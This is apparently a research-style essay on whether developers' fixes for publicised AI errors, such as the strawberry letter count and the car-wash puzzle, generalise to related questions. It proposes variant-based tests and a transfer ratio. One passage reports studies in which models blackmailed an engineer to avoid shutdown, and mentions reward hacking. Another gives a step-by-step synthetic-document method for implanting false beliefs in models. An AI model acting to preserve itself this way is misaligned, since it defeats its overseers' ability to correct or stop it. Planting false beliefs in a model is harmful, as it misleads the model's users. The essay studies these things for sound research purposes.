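Suppose a model repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The developer would collect questions that bring out the myth, write good answers, and train the model on them along with ordinary conversations, so that its other answers stay the same. The training may correct the model's answers to those questions and little else. The developer can't test the repair with the same questions, because the model has been trained on them.

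Training a model on a narrow topic can damage its general performance, even when every training statement is true. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on false statements about capital cities and another on matching true ones. The first copy's score on a 14,042-question general exam fell by 4.4 percentage points, and the second's fell by about 4.1. When they repeated this with statements about the spleen, the losses were about 8.0 and 7.8 points, so almost all of the damage in both experiments came from the narrow training rather than the false content.

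The most detailed account of a company training a model against a publicised failure concerns the model's behaviour, so it applies to factual errors only by analogy. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests.

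| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the similar dilemmas improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure in those audits, although its training conversations looked much less like the test. The subject matter alone was not enough, since the rate stayed at 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

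Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Anthropic trained models on documents describing different intended values, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models generalised to different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. Ye and colleagues described the same difficulty with editing a model's weights, since many rules can fit a single example.

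A model can apply the reasons against blackmail to new dilemmas, but it can't work out from a principle who runs Halvorsen Lines. An error like the one in Millbank is closer to the blackmail case, because a developer could teach a model to check whether two businesses with the same name are the same business. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

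### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated texts that present a chosen claim as true. In April 2025 Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it could implant all but the most implausible false claims. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained this way gave wrong advice about baking cakes. The researchers wanted to use false beliefs in safety research, for example to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible falsehoods.

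A developer could use the same method to replace the brain myth with the claim that people use virtually all of their brains. These steps follow the version that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed from Wang's:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including evidence and consequences. For the brain, these might cover what scans show and why damage to almost any area causes some loss.
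2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then thinks up specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document once.
4. Put a short marker in front of each document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the chat model on the mixture, counting every token in the loss except the marker.

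Without the marker and the web pages, models tended to bring up the new fact in answers about unrelated subjects. The marker probably helps because the model learns to expect many documents on one topic only after it, and users never type it.

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every claim, at a cost of roughly $80. Claims usually started to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With the total held at 40,000, using more distinct writing prompts barely affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on tasks that required the model to apply the claim. A developer who trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases and tested only the reported question could therefore wrongly conclude that the error was thoroughly fixed.

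Documents also seem to teach facts better than question-and-answer examples. Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents about Claude's principles into conversations and found that models recalled the content less well. They suggest that a model trained on examples of its own character stating unfamiliar facts may learn that the character makes things up. But Slocum and colleagues got equally good results from conversations when they computed the loss on the user's words as well as the assistant's. The findings may therefore differ because the user's words are commonly left out of the loss.

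### How deeply models hold implanted facts

To test whether a model trained on thousands of documents merely recites them, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

They first tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it. The tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They then tested whether the model kept the belief when challenged. They told the model it had been trained on something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

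Finally, they tested the model with probes, simple classifiers used to predict from its internal vectors whether a statement is true. In the strictest version, on a smaller Llama model, they searched for any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Could the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
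| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The probe's detection of false facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected that difference instead. Results for events after the cutoff are also less impressive than they look, because the unedited model already found many of those false versions plausible.

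In a test of six facts on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, longer reasoning did almost nothing to undo the beliefs. In one case, the model's output described 350°F as the common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer.

Prompting did about as well as synthetic documents on the practical tasks. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the best one. But prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, which suggests that their underlying beliefs had not changed. AlphaEdit, the weight editor that protects stored facts, did poorly on almost everything. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit works on short statements and is better suited to changes like replacing one chief executive with another. The researchers had to split a story of several paragraphs into single sentences, which did not form a coherent whole.

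The results also depend on the test used. The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly rejected it when asked to criticise a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates part of Wang's work, treats measurement as the core problem because language models "don't have crisp beliefs we can easily check".

Later research found further limits and side effects. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with three billion weights updated related beliefs to fit a new fact but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with eight billion weights was better at leaving unrelated beliefs unchanged but didn't always update the related ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on one topic leaves recognisable traces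 in a model's internal activity, and that attempts to reduce them also affected how strongly the model held the false fact. A model trained this way is therefore an imperfect stand-in for one that learned the same fact among millions of others.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report another side effect. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up Ondari River. The paper's method is meant to avoid a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with a labelled statement of the claim before each document, so that the model would treat any claim in that position as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new claims without citing the prompt in 86% of its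 answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training. When challenged, it abandoned the claim more often than models with the claim trained into their weights.

A company that corrects errors through its system prompt might like such a model, but a false statement in the slot would be just as persuasive as a correction. Sutradhar and Roger see the method as a tool for research rather than for deployed models. They also count an answer as a failure if it mentions the prompt, but a user might want to know where a correction came from.

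The method is weaker still when the goal is to change a model's behaviour by changing what it believes that behaviour means. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not stop models that learned to reward hack from misbehaving more broadly.

### From implanting falsehoods to correcting them

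Most of these researchers implanted falsehoods to create models with false beliefs for safety research. A company correcting an error wants to implant a true claim instead. This is easier in one respect, because a true claim should contradict less of what the model has already learned.

But the success of training depends on how much probability the model already gives a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most tests. If a model has learned a myth from thousands of pages, it may give the truth as low a probability as the inverse cube law had. The experiments suggest a developer could correct an obscure technical falsehood with a few thousand documents, but a deeply learned myth might need many more.

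This method would suit Holmen's case poorly. ChatGPT had no consistent false belief about him, so the documents would have to supply facts about a private person, and training on thousands of them would make the model more likely to mention him. If the documents denied the murders, they would also repeatedly put his name beside the accusation.

Tian and Rizoiu tested correction more directly by teaching models false capitals and then the true ones. They checked each model with direct questions and a game. In the game, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. A fixed program then used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The model was never told that a choice depended on its answers.

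After the corrective training, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, the program picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals but received the same corrective training scored 88.4%.

The game went badly because the models had become almost useless at answering the yes-or-no questions, and answered "true" about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The old falsehood was not the cause, since the program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. In this version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements beside true ones, which is closer to what the web contains, the corrected models scored 82.7% in the game. The severe failure also comes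 from only three runs of one model, and in two other model families the corrective training harmed even the models that had never learned a falsehood. Still, all of the broken models would have passed a test that asked only the direct question.

### News coverage as training data

A company that trains a new model on later data may correct an error without trying to. If newspapers have reported the error, their articles can enter the training data. These articles usually contain both the correct answer and the false one, which is often in the headline.

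The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each continuation of some opening words matches how often that continuation follows them in the data. Suppose 300 pages say that people use a tenth of their brains and 100 say that they use virtually all, before a chatbot's error becomes news. A model that fits these pages perfectly gives the myth a probability of 75%. Then 400 news articles each quote the myth once and correct it once.

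A model that ignores the words around a claim would now have 700 statements of the myth and 500 of the truth, so its probability for the myth would fall to 58%. If only half of the articles included the correction, it would be 70%. A model that took those words into account could learn that a chatbot made the mistake and still give the myth a probability of 75%, because an article's accurate sentence "The chatbot said people use a tenth of their brains" isn't evidence about how to complete a sentence that begins "People use". Real models probably fall between the two.

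When a model invents an accusation, news coverage of the error can add the accusation to later training data. Presumably no pages linked Holmen to a murder before the news about him, so the coverage can't have made that association rarer. A good model should still learn from the coverage that the story was false.

The reputation of the newspapers may help less than one would hope. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, the model accepted the claims about equally well. But all the documents agreed with each other, so the experiment did not test whether a national newspaper's report would outweigh a hundred copies of a rumour. It did matter that the documents supported the claim directly and consistently. An article that spends half its length explaining a false claim does not support the correction very directly or consistently.

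### Whether a model learns the denial or the claim

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately training models on debunked claims. Fact-checked falsehoods, each labelled as false and paired with a correction, would make up 5–10% of fine-tuning tokens. This is meant to teach the model to recognise how misinformation is worded as well as which claims are wrong. It works only if the model learns the label along with the claim, which weight-editing methods often failed to achieve in the "is not" tests by Liu and colleagues.

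In their bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts, on corrected versions of those posts, or on neutral text. The posts, from January 2020, claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's fires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and 24 of them were charged over fires that police alleged were deliberate. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

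| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Wrong decisions based on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

For the last column, the researchers asked each model how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether its answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The correct number is no higher than 50.

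The corrected posts did not clearly teach the false claim, since the difference between three answers and one could easily be chance. They also led to fewer wrong decisions than the neutral text did. But they didn't teach the right number, 24, which none of the models gave by the end of training.

A second experiment showed that the phrase "arrests for arson" caused the error. Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined either number with either description. Passages about "arrests for arson" led models to assert such arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. Passages that described charges over alleged deliberate fires never did, even with the inflated number. A fact-check that corrects the figure but keeps the phrase "arson arrests" could therefore teach a later model most of the original story.

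This evidence comes from one set of claims and a small number of answers, and the corrected posts differed from ordinary news articles, which often repeat a falsehood at length before rejecting it. A developer could separate the effects by training matched models on articles that assert a claim, articles that quote and deny it, and articles that state only the truth, then asking each model the same questions.

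### How old errors return

Like a weight edit, fine-tuning is lost when the developer trains a new model from scratch. The old false pages go into the data again unless somebody removes them, and the training examples that fixed the previous model help only if the developer reuses them. Developers don't always do so. Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the dilemmas that resembled its blackmail test, then switched to methods that generalised better. That change was deliberate, but a company could also drop an old fix by accident when it reorganises its training data.

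Removing the false pages works only if the new model is trained from scratch. Some releases may instead continue training from existing weights, which already contain the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu gave models that had learned false capitals 2,048 further training updates on text that did not mention the affected countries. The number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Leaving the false capitals out of further training therefore did not correct the error, but training on the true capitals suppressed it.

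An error can also change form between versions. As training on the mixture containing the misleading bushfire posts continued, the models gave the number 183 in fewer replies, falling from 22 to 3 out of 48. But their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because they had replaced 183 with other numbers that were also too high. A reporter who checked only whether the model still said 183 would usually have concluded that the error was fixed.

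Later training does not necessarily undo a repair. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's principles, then applied reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour. The improvement from the documents lasted, and the models continued to get better. But the reinforcement learning encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Training in mathematics or programming would not reinforce a corrected fact about a small business in this way, so after each update a developer would have to retest the model on the original question and on others kept out of the training data.

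## Whether a fix for a public example covers its variants

Once an error is widely known, a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that the underlying problem was fixed. The developer may have blocked that wording or trained the model on it, or the model may have learned the answer from online discussion of the error. To find out more, an outsider has to ask related questions that nobody has published. Reporters did not do this with Google's liver-test summaries.

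The best-documented examples are the questions of how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry" and whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Models get these wrong through faulty reasoning, not because they learned a false fact from a web page. A model that recommends walking, for example, overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash. Results from these questions therefore apply most directly to errors like the one in Millbank, where Google's system combined true facts badly.

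### A test that an outsider can run

The test uses five kinds of question, shown here for the car wash.

| Kind of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published wording | The viral question, word for word | Drive |
| Rewording | "The car's filthy and there's a car wash round the corner. Go on foot or take the car?" | Take the car |
| Same structure, new content | "My bike needs new brakes and the repair shop is two doors away. Should I leave the bike at home?" | No |
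| Consequence | "I walked to the car wash from home. Where is my car now?" | At home |
| Nearby question with a different answer | "I'm buying a gift card at the car wash 50 metres away. Walk or drive?" | Walk |

The gift-card idea, from *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), detects a model that has only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up.

Testing a fix on new content is fair when the errors share a cause, as they do when a system keeps confusing businesses with the same name. It is often the wrong test for a false fact. Teaching a model that Piotr Lenz runs Halvorsen Lines, for example, gives us no reason to expect a different answer about Corrigan Foods.

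The tester should write the questions before seeing any answers, with at least ten of each kind, not counting the published wording. One rewording is not enough, because models are sensitive to trivial changes. *In Other Words* cites earlier research in which adding or omitting a punctuation mark affected the results. Crossing two lists in a grid is an easy way to produce many questions. Willison (2026) describes how Dylan Castillo crossed eight animals with six vehicles to investigate whether developers had trained their models on Willison's well-known test, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. For letter counting, the grid could pair each of twenty words with each of five letters.

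Each question then needs about ten attempts, each in a new chat. *The Carwash Test*, by Christopher Horrocks (chorrocks online), sets sensible rules for this: ask once, count the first response, don't ask "are you sure?", and delete the chat afterwards so it is less likely to influence later runs. Besides the usual details of an error report, the tester should record the model and whether extended thinking was on.

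Testers should run the public example and its variants with web search on and again with it off. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a session on a website where models answer and debate users' questions, one model recommended driving and cited web coverage that gave the puzzle's answer and reported which models pass it.

Finally, the tester should ask an older version the same questions. Reporters usually hear about a fix too late to test the product as it was before, but developers often keep dated versions available through their programming interfaces. For example, Li and colleagues used a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that has September 29, 2025 in its name.

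| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the published wording improves | A stored answer, or training on that one question | The variants are harder |
| Rewordings improve, new content does not | A classifier, a line in the system prompt, or training on paraphrases | The model learned the answer from online discussion |
| Answers improve only with search on | A corrected page, or an article about the puzzle | Searching makes the system spend longer on the question |
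| The app improves, the programming interface does not | A filter or system prompt in the app | The two use different thinking settings |
| Variants improve, nearby questions get worse | Training that taught the answer without the reason | A general shift towards cautious answers |
| Every kind improves | Better reasoning, or a repair of the whole class of errors | Training on a large set of similar puzzles |

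Testing an older version of the model helps to distinguish some of these fixes. If the older version has improved too, the change is probably outside the weights, for instance in what search returns. None of the patterns proves which fix was made, because different fixes can produce the same answers and the developer can change several things at once.

### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarise how far an improvement extends beyond the famous question. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the shares of right answers to the published wording before and after the fix, and *v*₀ and *v*₁ the shares for held-out variants, which are questions that share the cause of the error but played no part in the fix. Then

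transfer ratio = (*v*₁ − *v*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose a fix raises a model's accuracy from 10% to 98% on the published wording and from 12% to 40% on the variants. The gains are 88 and 28 points, so the ratio of the variant gain to the published-wording gain is 28/88, or about 0.32. Someone who tried only the published wording would think the error had almost disappeared, although the model still gets most of the variants wrong.

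The ratio is a rough estimate. If each of the four percentages came from 100 independent attempts, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.45. Asking ten questions ten times each gives a less precise estimate than 100 independent attempts, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. If performance on the published wording has barely improved, the ratio is meaningless, because a small chance difference in the denominator can make it enormous.

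It also has to leave out the nearby questions. Imagine a patch that makes the model answer "drive" to every question about walking or driving. The published wording would rise from 10% to 100% and the variants from 12% to 100%, for a ratio of 0.98. The same model would tell people to drive 50 metres for a gift card. Li and colleagues measure this separately, using what they call selectivity:

selectivity = share answering "drive" when the car is needed − share answering "drive" when it is not

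A perfect model scores 1, and one that always says "drive" scores 0.

### Counting the letter *r*

A model receives "strawberry" as tokens rather than as ten letters. GPT-4, for example, receives "str", "aw" and "berry". Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) found in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that sixteen ways of writing the word, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, use 22 different tokens. The model has to learn the spelling of each token from its training text.

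In their appendix, Rabe and colleagues report that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the famous question correctly when asked directly, but could still get slight variations wrong. The appendix shows failures by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini miscounted when the researchers misspelled "strawberry" with an extra *r* and added a bracket, and other failures involved misspelled and invented words. The researchers selected these examples from "a few attempts" and don't report how many variants the models got right, so the appendix doesn't show how common the failures were.

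A month later, Dataconomy's *GPT 5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) reported that OpenAI's newest model got even the direct question wrong, while Claude, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Copilot all answered three. The earlier success may have come from a different thinking setting or from chance.

A second appendix presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. This is plausible, but screenshots of answers can't establish it. The puzzle had been popular for well over a year by then, so the right answer would have appeared many times in training data drawn from ordinary web pages, without anybody at the company deciding to include it.

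The paper's main experiment shows that a low transfer ratio can occur without a patch for the public example. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same data in the same order, but gave one of them extra information about the spelling of each token. When asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. On 2,450 similar questions about other words, the ordinary model was right 12.6% of the time and the modified one only 27.4%. If the two strawberry answers count as 0% and 100%, the transfer ratio is 14.8/100, or about 0.15. A reporter would probably have suspected a patch, but neither model had any special training on the question. The spelling information had a general but weak effect, which happened to be enough to correct the answer for "strawberry".

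On April 28, 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced "at long last" that the chatbot could count the *r*'s in "strawberry". Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that the chatbot repeatedly found only one. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the reporter an answer of two.

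"Cranberry" is an easy variant because it ends in the same five letters as "strawberry" and also has three *r*'s. If OpenAI had taught the model even a crude rule such as "berries have three *r*'s", it would have answered correctly, though the same rule would have failed on "blueberry", which has two. The failure on "cranberry" therefore suggests a fix tied closely to one word. A few days later, an anonymous blogger, smileplease (2026), posted a screenshot in *how many e's are in strawberry?* and suspected that ChatGPT had learned to say three whichever letter people asked about. That would resemble the weight edits that spread an inserted answer to every question about the edited subject, but the evidence is one screenshot.

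Both news outlets raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer. Their tests can't distinguish between a stored reply, deliberate training on the question, and frequent discussion of it in the training data. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 that month, so the improvement may have come from the new model.

A fix that also covers variants should be possible. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied letter counting in open models with two to nine billion weights. When the models had to give the count immediately, they were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among one, two and three. Yet simple classifiers could read information about the right count from the models' early and middle layers. A few components in the last layers made the right answer less probable. Training that weakened this suppression might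 help with thousands of words, rather than just the one word that improves when a model is trained to associate "strawberry" with "three".

### The car-wash question before anyone could fix it

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted replies from four chat assistants to the car-wash question. All four recommended walking. Four days later, Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models, published a much larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Wunderlich asked each model the question without a system prompt and made it choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasons.

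Eleven of the 53 models chose the correct answer, "drive", the first time. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times per model, only five were right every time: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another fifteen were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar, one of the original eleven, had first chosen "drive" for a bizarre reason, that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten repeats it made the same argument but wrongly concluded "walk".

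Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Most of the models did worse, but the result also suggests that many people answer such questions without much thought.

All five reliable models were available before Kévin's post, and their developers had at most four days to react to it. Unless the puzzle had circulated earlier, those models answered it correctly because they could already solve this kind of problem. Later tests of the same versions can therefore show how well that ability extends to variants, with little risk that training on the puzzle explains the result.

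### Pairs of questions

Li and colleagues ran such a test in July 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which changing one fact reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. Ten models then each answered every question seven times. The last column covers 16 scenarios in which some object has to be at the destination, as with the car wash.

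| Model | Right when the hidden requirement applies | Wrongly applies it when it doesn't | Right on car-wash-type questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | Not reported |

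Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an ability that extends beyond the published wording. It passed the original question every time in February and every car-wash-type scenario in July. But on a second, larger collection of questions, which let models answer freely, it was right 81% of the time on the car-wash type.

Opus 4.6's improvement over Sonnet 4.5 also shows a weakness in the transfer ratio. Sonnet 4.5 got the published question right in none of Wunderlich's ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in all ten, a gain of 100 points. On Li's car-wash-type questions, the gain was 31 points, from 69% to 100%. The ratio is 0.31, almost the same as in the invented example above, but the variants in that example reached only 40%, while Opus 4.6 had no errors left to remove. The two Claude models also differ in size and the tests in format, so this comparison illustrates the weakness but doesn't measure the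 effect of a fix. A low ratio is worrying only if the variants still have room to improve, so it should always be reported with the four percentages used to calculate it.

All ten models wrongly applied the hidden requirement more often than they missed it, so testing only the questions where it applies made every model look better than it was. The same problem affects tests of fixes. Li and colleagues tried an instruction that told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. The model's score on questions where the requirement applied barely changed, but it wrongly applied the requirement to the other questions 31 percentage points more often, and selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Only one of twelve other combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. The large gains from prompting in Jo's car-wash experiments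 came from one question that always had the same answer, so they might also have been smaller if Jo had included questions about gift cards.

A model can also give the right answer without putting much weight on the reason. Li and colleagues measured this in seven open models with the score

*s* = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They compared the car wash with a coffee shop at the same distance, where nobody needs to bring a car. These are two of the results at 10 metres.

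| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash | Change | Preferred answer for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 | Walk |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | Drive |

The need to bring the car moved Qwen's score slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B's, but only GPT-OSS-120B reached the right answer, because it had little preference for walking to begin with. In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee. A model that treated the car as essential would have preferred driving by a steady margin at every distance.

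This method makes a model answer immediately, but most people don't use models that way. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B had to give reasons and chose "drive" in only one of ten attempts. The method's scores are better evidence about what influences an answer than about what users will read.

### Retests of newer models

The ChatGPT announcement in April 2026 also covered the car wash question, but the two news reports disagree on whether it was fixed. 9to5Google found that ChatGPT now answered the published question correctly, whereas GPT-5.5 recommended walking when TechRadar's reporter tried it. In TechRadar's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recommended walking, while Gemini and Grok both answered that the car had to come too. Grok's answer included the fact that the question had become a popular test.

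Horrocks's results suggest that the disagreement comes partly from whether thinking is switched on. His question puts the car wash 100 feet away and does not use the viral wording. *The Carwash Test* describes twenty runs in March, of which roughly half failed. *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports 21 failures in 51 new runs in May, though with a different mix of products. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking. With it on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving.

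Opper's debate website adds a few undated answers from GPT-5.5. The model chose "walk" for the published wording in *I want to wash my car* and for a slightly different wording in *I want to wash my car and the carwash is 50 meters*.

| Source | Wording | Thinking | Answer from ChatGPT or GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9to5Google | Published | Not stated | Drive |
| TechRadar | Published | Not stated | Walk |
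| Horrocks | 100 feet | Off | Walk |
| Horrocks | 100 feet | On | Drive |
| Opper | Published | Not stated | Walk |
| Opper | Slightly reworded | Not stated | Walk |

The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.5 can solve the problem when it reasons first and often fails when it doesn't. ChatGPT may then have passed for some users and failed for others because it reasoned more for some than for others. OpenAI could also have gradually rolled out a stored answer or an extra instruction in the app. Twenty attempts at each thinking setting, in the app and through the programming interface, would probably show which explanation is right.

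In Horrocks's results, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word. He concludes that they shared one response path, which could mean that ChatGPT used the same fast model under all four names. GPT-5.2 without thinking did recommend driving in Microsoft's Copilot, but Horrocks had added an instruction there to use "only your own reasoning", which alone may have helped.

Horrocks also saw DeepSeek R1 fail in late April and pass on May 3, and is careful not to claim that DeepSeek fixed it because of the test. It may not have been fixed, since each result comes from one run, and a model that is right half the time will fail and then pass in a quarter of pairs of runs.

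Newer models don't always do better on the famous question. Mistral's chatbot was right in two of its three modes in March, but in none after the company replaced its model. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all ten of Wunderlich's attempts. Opus 4.7 chose driving in Horrocks's test, but in another debate on Opper's *I want to wash my car* it first suggested walking to the car wash and then driving home in a clean car. Opus 4.8 chose "drive" in the one Opper poll that included it.

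### Narrow patches or better reasoning

A broader set of traps gives some idea of whether models improved on this kind of problem in general. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve models on 1,145 requests that look like planning or arithmetic but can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't produce a plan anyway. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30% of the time. The researchers rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but comparisons between successive versions of a model are still informative.

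| Kind of trap | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool lacks something the task needs | 36.9% | 52.8% | 27.2% | 30.3% |
| The setting makes the task impossible | 32.9% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| The task defies time or biology | 41.9% | 42.9% | 48.8% | 62.5% |
| A lookalike replaces the real thing | 45.4% | 46.4% | 51.1% | 63.1% |

GPT-5.5 improved most, by about 16 points, on missing prerequisites, the kind of trap closest to the car wash, and hardly at all on the last two kinds, where Claude improved most. OpenAI had an obvious reason to work on missing prerequisites after its models' failures went viral, so the gain could be a sign of group-level repair, in which a developer fixes a whole class of errors instead of the one people reported. It could equally be a side effect of other changes between the two models. Either way, a patch for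 the viral question alone would not explain a gain on questions about slotted spoons.

Li's pairs are further evidence against narrow patching. On average, the ten models wrongly applied the hidden requirement in 19% of car-wash-type questions, where the mistake is to bring the car unnecessarily, and in 21% to 28% of the other types. If developers had drilled their models to say "drive" in response to the car-wash question, the car-wash rate should have been higher than the others. The average could hide a patch in one model, and it does not cover GPT-5.5.

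Models often already have the knowledge they need. Wu and colleagues took answers in which four models had noticed a problem but complied anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the distracting task. The models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. In the Opper debate, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 switched to "drive" after reading the other models' arguments. A developer can therefore improve many answers at once by getting the model to check a plan before recommending it, without teaching it anything about car washes.

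The evidence so far suggests that ChatGPT's fix for "strawberry" was narrow, though it comes from only a handful of questions. Correct answers to the car wash question seem to come from better reasoning, which some models had before the question spread and others show only when they think first. No published test of variants appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. These models would probably solve both puzzles easily with thinking on, so a test would be more informative if it used unpublished pairs of questions with thinking off or at its lowest setting.

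## Errors that were publicised compared with errors that were not

The strawberry and car-wash questions both became famous, so retesting them can't show what happens to errors that stay obscure. To measure the effect of publicity, a researcher has to take a set of similar errors, only some of which were publicised, and retest them all later.

### What a fair comparison needs

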